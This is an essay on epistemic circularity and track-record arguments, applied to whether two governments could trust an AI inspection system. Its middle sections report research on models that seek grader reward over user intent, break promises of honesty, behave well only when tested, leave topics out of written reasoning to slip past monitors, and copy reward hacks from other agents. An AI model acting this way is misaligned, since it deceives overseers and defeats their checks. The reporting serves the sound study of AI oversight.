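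Roxanne never looks in the tank, so she checks each reading of her fuel gauge only against itself. A needle stuck at "full" would have earned the same perfect score. This is the simplest form of bootstrapping. Few real drivers would make this mistake because, as Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, they notice that the needle sinks as they drive and rises when they fill up.

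Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne reads the needle with good eyesight, the gauge is accurate, and generalising from a large sample is reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she comes to know that the gauge is reliable, which almost nobody accepts.

### Alston's track-record argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, had already found the same structure in the much more respectable record of sense perception when he asked how anyone could show that perception is reliable. Suppose someone looks out of the window and believes that there is a goldfinch outside. Alston can check by looking for himself, but then he relies on perception too. A camera only postpones the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph, and if a second instrument reads the photograph, somebody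 has to read that instrument.

Suppose Alston checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finds that 97% are true. His premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable, but he treats perception as reliable when judging which beliefs are true. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He called a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source, and he thought that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

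Alston concluded that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. This depends on his claim that people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable. If seeing a tree doesn't justify believing it is there without a justified belief that sight is reliable, he asked, why would the two together be enough without a further belief that this combination is reliable? The demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, and he saw no reason not to stop at seeing the tree.

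He accepted that the argument could not persuade anyone who really doubted perception, because that person would reject the premises. He later added a more damaging limitation, which is that the argument doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones, because crystal-ball gazers can also say that if their method is reliable, its record will show it.

Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, think these limits are a more serious problem for Alston's position than he realised. They define giving someone a reason as offering something that person would recognise as a reason if they reasoned consistently from their own principles. Epistemically circular arguments cannot do this when the source is in dispute, and rivals need reasons of this kind. If one government judged the inspector's record by trusting the inspector, the record might conceivably justify that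 government's own confidence, if Alston is right, but it would give the other government no reason to sign.

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen generalised the puzzle in 2002 as the problem of easy knowledge. If a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, they can learn that it is reliable far too easily, by doing what Roxanne did. Requiring them to know first that the source is reliable would prevent this, but they would then have to check it against another source, which they would also have to check first. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, they would eventually return to one they had already used. So knowledge seems to be either too easy or impossible. *Easy Knowledge Revisited (2025)* makes the case for the easy side by asking why people shouldn't use a method to certify itself if it really is legitimate.

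Michael Bergmann argued in 2004 that epistemic circularity can be malignant or benign, depending on whether the person doubts the source. People who suspect they are colour-blind cannot reassure themselves by looking at more colours, since the suspicion undermines every belief they would use. But people with no such doubts may learn that their colour vision is reliable partly by using it. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), which criticises this defence, Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs cannot resolve doubts but replies that people seldom doubt their own faculties.

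This is plausible for eyesight, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not explain what is wrong with Roxanne. She does not doubt the gauge and is merely ignorant about it, yet she still seems to learn nothing. The distinction clearly applies to the governments. They began by doubting the inspector, so any attempt to clear it using its own reports would be malignant.

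### Barnett's diagnosis

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes an instrument she has no reason to think reliable. In his view, it is a mistake to believe a questionable source about anything, and using it to assess itself is no worse than using it for other purposes.

Some philosophers would let Roxanne believe each reading but not conclude that the gauge is reliable. Barnett replies that they cannot easily say where she should stop. If she is right to believe ten readings, the gauge has been right ten times in a row. A gauge that pointed at random to one of five marks would do that about once in ten million attempts, so she could hardly accept the ten successes and stay undecided about the gauge. The small risks of error in each belief do not add up to much over ten readings, since a gauge that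 is right 99.9% of the time gets all ten right about 99% of the time.

Barnett also works out how far to trust a source of unknown quality. Suppose that a source answering yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be infallible or merely guessing. Its *expected reliability* is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

If there is no other evidence about the answer, and the source is equally prone to both kinds of error, people should be 75% confident in what it reports, however many questions they ask. Anyone who became more confident in the answers would also have to become more confident in the source, without having learned anything about it.

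A source can also vouch for itself, but how much this should count depends on what else the source might be. If people ask this source whether it is infallible and it answers yes, the chance that it is infallible rises from a half to two-thirds, because a guesser would have answered no half the time. But if the source might also be always wrong, and all three possibilities are equally likely at the start, the same answer is less useful, because an always-wrong source would also say yes. The chances of infallible, guessing and always wrong become 40%, 20% and 40%, and the expected reliability stays at 50%. So if the governments ask the inspector whether it is honest, a yes makes it slightly less likely that the system is muddled, but a deceitful system would give the same answer.

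Barnett suggests that people may rely on their own faculties, such as sight and memory, without first verifying them, but may not rely on outside sources in the same way. If this is right, Alston's argument about perception may be acceptable even though Roxanne's argument about the gauge is not. The governments would also have a starting point, since their officers can check a machine with their own eyes.

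### When a record counts

Despite their disagreement, most of these philosophers could accept that a record counts in a source's favour to the extent that a failure could have been detected without relying on the source. Bondy similarly calls a track-record argument epistemically circular only if nobody has independently checked the source's output, and he observes that most such arguments outside philosophy are not circular. He adds that crystal balls and tea leaves can also produce self-supporting records, so such a record does not help distinguish a good source from a bad one.

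Independent checking makes a large difference to what a record can show. Suppose the inspector is equally likely to be infallible or guessing, and a government asks it whether each of five places contains a launcher. If the officers who hid the mock launchers find that all five answers are right, the chance that the inspector is infallible rises from 50% to 97%, because a guesser has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If nobody checks the answers, the chance stays at 50% however many answers the inspector gives.

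When nobody can check a witness's answers against the facts, checking them against each other is a partial substitute. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that people can reasonably use a witness's testimony to judge the witness, if the testimony is rich and they assess it critically. A careless witness will eventually contradict something said earlier, and hearers can notice this without other evidence. The governments could ask the inspector about the same launchers from different angles and on different days. This would expose confusion fairly well, but it would not expose a competent liar.

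Even a properly marked record is incomplete evidence that an AI system more capable than its checkers is reliable. People may rely on the system in situations that differ from the tests, the system may behave well only because someone is judging it, and the checkers may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A situation unlike the tests

Alston defined reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations in which a source normally works, so perception can be reliable even if it would fail in a world run by a demon. A test record likewise shows reliability only in cases like those tested. If the inspector makes no mistakes in 1,000 tests, a government can be 95% confident that the inspector errs in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases, but a rival with something to hide will look for a case unlike them.

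AI systems can pass tests for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples. A program that seemed to have learned to collect a coin in a video game had learned to run to the right. A system for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Both systems did well on their tests, and neither was trying to mislead anyone.

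More varied tests reduce this gap. If the designers put the coin somewhere else, or use X-rays from a new hospital, the mistake becomes obvious. The governments could keep changing how and where they hide mock launchers, and each change the inspector copes with is a reason to expect it to cope with the next. But they would still depend on their own ability to imagine how the rival might hide launchers.

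### Behaving well for the grader

Varied tests help less if the system behaves well *because* it is being tested. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the system's output and training strengthens whatever scored well. A system may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, call the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of system behave identically, so they have the same record.

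The researchers found a way to tell whether a model was following its grader or its users. They took two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies wrote code the way they had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers chose harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was correct. They didn't simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

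They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. In 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

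| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late version after it had learned that graders reward honesty would have seen it keep its word 91% of the time. That fairly good record would have been a very poor guide to what the same model did under the opposite belief.

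These versions of o3 had no safety training, and they are not the model that OpenAI released. The results also cover only coding tasks and a few preferences, and Højmark and colleagues warn against assuming that a model seeks reward everywhere because it does so in one setting. But the experiment shows that ordinary training for capability can produce this kind of sensitivity without anyone intending it. Deliberately rewarding cheating on tests made it much stronger in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, where the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

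A clean test record cannot rule out a system that is accurate only when it detects a test. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the inspector is reliable, a 40% chance that it guesses and a 10% chance that it is accurate only when it detects a test. The inspector then answers five yes-or-no test questions correctly. The chance that it guesses falls to 2%, and the chance that it is reliable rises to 82%. But the chance that it is accurate only when it detects a test also rises, from 10% to 16%. The inspector was five times as likely to be reliable as to be accurate only in tests before it answered the questions, and that ratio would be the same after a thousand more correct test answers.

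Højmark and colleagues' method is a partial remedy because it involves changing what the system expects and observing what it does, instead of asking about its motives. The governments could train one copy of the inspector on documents describing examiners who reward exposing violations, and another on documents describing examiners who reward reassuring reports. If the two copies gave different reports about the same images, neither government should rely on the inspector. If they gave the same reports, that would be much better evidence of honesty than another perfect score, though it would not test for motives unrelated to examiners.

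### What the monitors can see

The strength of a good record as evidence also depends on how much misbehaviour the checkers would have noticed. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system's misbehaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from these tests that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

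One such property is that models have needed to write down their working to solve hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about six. If a model can do this much without writing anything, a monitor that reads its reasoning has less to read.

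Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions than earlier models did. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

The researchers had instructed the models to leave things out, so the result shows only that they can. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful. But the ability still matters when people interpret a record. Suppose a system misbehaves in one task out of every hundred. If the monitor catches 80% of the misbehaviour, the system has about a 2% chance of getting through 500 tasks with a clean record. If the monitor catches only 20%, the chance is about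 37%, even though the system behaves no better. A clean record from a recent model may therefore be weaker evidence than the same record from an older model.

### Answers that nobody can mark

The remaining gap would exist even if the system always did its best and the monitors saw everything, because scoring the system's record requires someone who knows the right answers. On some questions, even experts are unsure.

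Research on AI safety is one of these subjects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for a human. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

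With 92 pairs, luck alone will often move a guesser's score by five points either way, so these scores don't show that the newest model is worse than a coin flip. But models released in a year of extraordinary results in mathematics showed no sign of improvement here, which is more telling. Nothing can check whether a research proposal is promising the way a kernel can check a proof, and a superb record on proofs is evidently weak evidence of how well a model will judge proposals. If the governments wanted an AI to choose between methods for verifying their agreement, its mathematical achievements would be a poor reason to accept its choice.

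If people agree with the experts' labels only about three-quarters of the time, the labels are not a very firm standard. When a model disagrees with a label, either the model or the experts might be wrong, and the score is the same either way. Suppose experts label a set of yes-or-no questions and get 80% of them right. Scored against those labels, a system that answered every question correctly would get 80%, while a system that had learned to reproduce the experts' answers, mistakes included, would get 100%, so anyone choosing by score would choose the less accurate system.

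The governments could ask several models and go with the majority, but this helps only if the models' mistakes are not closely related. They could also wait to see whether a promising proposal works, which often settles questions that experts cannot, but a government that has to sign this year will not have the result in time.

### Extending trust step by step

A defender of track records can reply that people have always trusted sources beyond what they could check. Alston mentions the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had tested Newton's mechanics for generations on planets they could see. In 1846 they used it to work out where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune within a degree of that position. If they had refused to trust the theory beyond the planets they had observed, they would not have known where to look.

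The governments could extend their trust in the inspector in the same gradual way. They could begin with missiles in silos, where they can open the doors afterwards and count. They could then move on to decoys, camouflaged launchers, and finally estimates of a building's computing capacity based on its power records. Each task would be only slightly harder to check than the last, and success at one would be a reason to expect success at the next. If accuracy falls from 99% to 97% to 92% along the way, the governments can see where to stop.

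This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that trust must end exactly where checking does, but the history of astronomy also shows how it can fail. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the successful prediction, used the same reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He predicted another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong close to the Sun, and its strong record elsewhere gave no sign of this. Astronomers found out only because they could keep looking. Each extension of trust therefore needs some way to detect failure, even a slow or expensive one.

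The reply also works better for competence than for honesty. Skill usually declines as tasks get harder, so performance on easier tasks gives some warning. But a system that behaves well because it expects a check may change when it can tell that no check is possible, and a perfect record up to that point would give no warning. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect reward-seeking models to fail when oversight is absent or flawed.

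To reduce this danger, the governments could keep testing the inspector during ordinary use. Each could hide mock launchers on its own territory for as long as the agreement lasted, without announcing when. If the inspector could not tell a mock launcher from a real one, it would not know which cases on that territory were tests, so it could not behave differently in the others. The tests would also show whether its accuracy was falling as methods of concealment changed.

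But an inspector that secretly favoured the rival would pass these tests easily. It would report every launcher that the government hid, mock or real, and keep quiet about the rival's. Even a long record would contain only cases in which such an inspector had a motive to be accurate.

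## When do several checks count for more than one?

An inspector that secretly favoured the rival would be easier to catch if the governments ran a second inspector, from a different maker, on the same images. Several of the views rely on agreement between checks like these. Goldman's novice can ask how many other experts agree, Wheeler's method needs a second compiler that does not share the first one's flaw, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg assume that the supports for a claim in their networks are independent. But a second check may add as much evidence as the first or none, so the number of checks is a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

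### The guru's followers

Goldman uses probability to show why a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word. Evidence supports a claim, H, to the extent that it is likelier if H is true than if H is false. When an expert, X, believes H, the strength of that evidence is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, believes H too, the novice should multiply this by

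P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

A slavish follower agrees with the guru whether or not the guru is right. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of someone who repeats a random 80% of what the guru believes, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Given what X has said, Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

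Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. Y may never have relied on X, as when Y is a second eyewitness or a scientist who ran a separate experiment. Or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and agreed only after answering them. Y's opinion is fully independent of X's if nothing links the two except the truth of the matter, but a partly independent opinion still adds some evidence. Independent experts may agree most of the time because both tend to be right, so frequent agreement is not by itself a sign that one copied the other.

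David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a thousand people compared several gurus carefully and most of them chose this one, a novice can learn something about the guru from their choice. But once the novice has taken that choice into account, the followers' agreement on a particular claim adds nothing. Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who discussed Roxanne's fuel gauge) proposes a rule in *Belief Dependence*. If someone could predict with certainty that two or twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. By this rule, ten countries that each tested the inspector before adopting it would give the two governments more evidence than ten that bought it because a neighbour had.

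### What a second pass is worth

Suppose that half of all candidate systems are honest, and that a test passes 95% of the honest ones and 10% of the dishonest ones. The chance that a system which passes is honest is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.905.

If the system then passes a second test with the same error rates, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.10²), or about 0.989. If the second laboratory copied the first one's result, the chance stays at 0.905, even though the governments now have two certificates.

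Even partial copying can substantially raise the risk that a system that passes both tests is dishonest. If the second laboratory copies the first 30% of the time and otherwise runs its own test, an honest system passes both with probability 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 0.917. A dishonest one passes both with probability 0.10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10), or 0.037. The chance that a system that passes both is honest is then about 0.961, which leaves a 3.9% risk, more than three times the 1.1% that two independent tests would leave.

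Laboratories that never communicate can still overlook the same thing. Suppose one dishonest system in twenty uses a trick that none of the laboratories tests for, and so passes each test as often as an honest system does. The other dishonest systems pass each test about 5.5% of the time, which keeps the overall pass rate for dishonest systems at 10%.

| Tests passed | Chance of honesty if errors are independent | Chance of honesty with the shared blind spot |
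|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 95.2% |

With the blind spot, the third test adds almost nothing, and no number of similar tests can raise the figure above 95.2%. One new test that exposed half of the systems using the trick would raise that limit to 97.6%. The governments would gain more from looking for what their tests have in common than from running more tests like them.

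### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers once hoped to make programs extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random cases.

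Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts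 as the most difficult, which fits this explanation.

Voting among three programs would still have been much more reliable than using one. An average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together about 37 times. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, so assuming independence would have underestimated the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than thirty.

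Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli (1991) say in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

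Separate teams build today's language models, but often with similar methods and data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a government that used both as checks would gain little more than it would from using one. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

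Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and found that the more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even when they came from different developers. They also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, and that differences in accuracy did not fully explain this.

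Newer models' errors are also correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three somewhat older models. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

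A formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. As k grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. A hundred of them would be worth about 2.5. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so a few of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

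A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

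### The case for cross-checking models

Using several models may still help catch sabotage. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, applies Thompson's problem to AI systems that write code. Someone may have trained a model to insert a flaw only in certain circumstances, and nobody can find this by reading its weights. McDanel proposes giving the same task to several models and measuring the probability each model assigns to the others' programs. Sound models should assign lower probability to code from a corrupted model, so users would choose the program to which the other models assign the highest probability.

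The figures on shared errors are weaker evidence against this proposal than against voting. They concern mistakes caused by common training or common difficulty, whereas a saboteur who corrupted one model would not have corrupted its competitors by doing so. But the proposal depends on two assumptions, which McDanel acknowledges. The first is that the models have diverse origins, and the pair from Google and Writer suggests that this is hard to judge from company names. The second is that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the program, because the method averages over the whole program. A competent saboteur would keep the change small, and a few altered words in a thousand would hardly affect the score.

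Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement. If two inspectors contradict each other about a building, at least one is wrong, and the governments know where to send someone. If both report that the building is harmless, the second report may add little to the first. Several models are therefore better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying that nothing is wrong.

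### Checkers that see each other's work

Checkers that would behave well separately may misbehave together if they can see what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to do this and to report any task they could not complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

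Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated every time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the shared record went on to cheat.

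The effect has limits. All the agents in the networks ran the same model, and none of them cheated on a second problem. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

The agents in the networks were copies of one model, so a shared disposition alone cannot explain why some cheated and others did not. What they had seen made a large difference. Inspectors that can read each other's reports may spread errors in a similar way, although copying a cheat is different from misreading an image. The governments could guard against this with little effort by sealing every inspector's report until all had reported.

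### What makes checks independent

The evidence suggests that the most obvious precaution, using models from different companies, achieves little. Hossain and colleagues compared leading models and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. They could not identify the cause. Separate training runs are not enough either, since two copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

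Mixing strong and weak models made the checks more independent. The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and checks need to be accurate as well as independent.

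Different methods probably provide more independence, as when metrologists measure a kilogram using different physics. Camouflage that fools every system trained on satellite images doesn't change a power meter's reading, and neither the camouflage nor a false meter reading would fool an inspector who opened the door. This is like Goldman's case of scientists who run separate experiments. The governments would lose much of the benefit if one AI system interpreted all three kinds of evidence.

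Inspectors with opposed interests are less likely to give the same dishonest report. If an American inspection system and a Chinese one both report that China complied, the American report adds evidence because that system's makers had no motive to hide a Chinese violation. A bribe or a planted flaw would have to reach both sides to corrupt both reports. But even if both systems are loyal, they might share a blind spot and miss the same launcher.

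### Whether independence must be taken on trust

The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may presume experts are independent unless something indicates otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. The studies of language models support Goldman's caution, and it is safer to presume that AI systems share errors until someone has measured whether they do.

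People can measure shared errors to some extent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which judges err together. The governments could do this with mock launchers. Suppose that each of two inspectors misses 5% of launchers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same launcher about once in 400. If both missed the same one once in 50, a trial with 200 mock launchers would produce about four joint misses, instead of the none or one expected from independent errors.

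The test becomes harder as the inspectors improve. If each missed only one launcher in a thousand, independence would imply one joint miss in a million. If the true rate of joint misses were one in ten thousand, the governments would need about 30,000 mock launchers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. If each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but never establish it for systems that must almost never fail.

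At that level of reliability, trust in independence is terminal trust, but people may still have reasons for it. Nobody can test whether physical hardware faults are independent either, but Butler and Finelli accept that assumption because engineers can put components in separate cases with separate power supplies. The governments could give similar reasons for relying on a satellite and a power meter together. Such reasons would be much harder to give for two language models, since nobody yet knows why language models share so many of their errors.

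## How instruments, institutions and people have held up when checking stopped with them

Whichever checks the two governments choose, they will eventually stop at an end point they have not checked. Other people have had to do the same, and in some cases it is now clear how reliable their end points were. These cases cannot show how often such trust goes wrong, because a corrupt end point becomes known only if somebody exposes it, and few people write about the sound ones. They do show what people trusted, what exposed the errors and how long that took.

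### A cylinder that could not be wrong

From 1889 until 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. National laboratories compared their own copies with it and used those copies to check everyone else's weights. Because the definition gave the cylinder a mass of exactly one kilogram, with no uncertainty (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014, *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States*), it was the only weight that could not be wrong, and the chain of checks ended there.

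The cylinder still gathered dirt, so the committee in charge ruled that the definition applied to its mass just after washing. By about 1990, the masses of the cylinder and some of its copies had drifted apart by as much as 50 micrograms, or one part in 20 million. Nobody could tell by comparing them whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it.

Handling wears a metal standard, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) rarely took out the metal cylinder that then defined the kilogram and used working copies instead. After a round of comparisons that ended in 1992, the cylinder stayed in its safe until the winter of 2013–14. New weighings then showed that the working copies had lost mass. According to the CIPM (2015), the committee that supervises the BIPM, the BIPM's mass unit had changed by 35 micrograms over 22 years. The BIPM had to update a decade of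 calibration certificates.

The error had probably already misled NIST, the American national standards institute. When NIST sent two of its prototypes to the BIPM in 2010 and 2011, they seemed to have gained 45 and 53 micrograms since 1999. NIST had compared its cylinders with one another and noticed no such change. Kubarych and Abbott inferred that the cylinders had all changed by nearly the same amount, which such comparisons cannot detect. The inference was sensible, but the BIPM's own drift probably explains much of the apparent gain. If so, NIST's checks had been roughly right, and the fault was in the link closer to the end point. Each comparison was so accurate that it passed the fault on almost undiminished, as in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's near-perfect chains.

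Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a constant of nature from quantum physics. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) describes two very different ways to determine a mass from the constant. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. The other method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

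*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of ten institutes. Six used Kibble balances, one a related device called a joule balance, and three silicon spheres. The results were statistically consistent, although the highest and lowest differed by about 60 micrograms. One Chinese weight disagreed with its companion by 195 micrograms. Nobody found a clear reason, and the organisers and the Chinese institute agreed to leave it out. The ten results were not fully independent, because the Taiwanese institute took several properties of its sphere from German measurements.

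Laboratories use a consensus value because the methods do not yet agree closely enough. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that the latest average put the old cylinder 15 micrograms below a kilogram. The experts settled on 12 because they limit each change to 5 micrograms for stability. In practice, the chain still ends partly in a committee's decision. The main gain so far is that errors should come to light sooner. Regular comparisons can now show that a faulty balance gives a different result from a silicon sphere, whereas the old working copies drifted for two decades before anyone took the cylinder out of its safe.

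### Thermometers before there were thermometers

The metrologists who replaced the cylinder started with an excellent standard, but the first makers of thermometers had none, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they would have needed another way to measure its temperature. They could mark where water froze and boiled, but without a thermometer they could not know whether these temperatures were always the same.

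In Chang's account, people started with touch. A fluid that rose in its tube whenever things felt hotter deserved some trust. They then let the fluid correct their sense of touch, since lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. With better instruments, they found the boiling point was less fixed than they had assumed. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking air out of a flask of water, and the water then reached about 112°C before it boiled. Steam turned out to be much steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using it to set the thermometer's upper fixed point.

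Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points still disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming any theory of heat, by comparing those of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities. Since nothing can have two temperatures at once, the mercury thermometers could not all be right.

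Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People adopt a standard without first justifying it, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. The process resembles Neurath's ship and supports the coherentist claim that inquiry can improve without a secure starting point. It was also slow, taking about 250 years to get from the first crude instruments to Regnault's.

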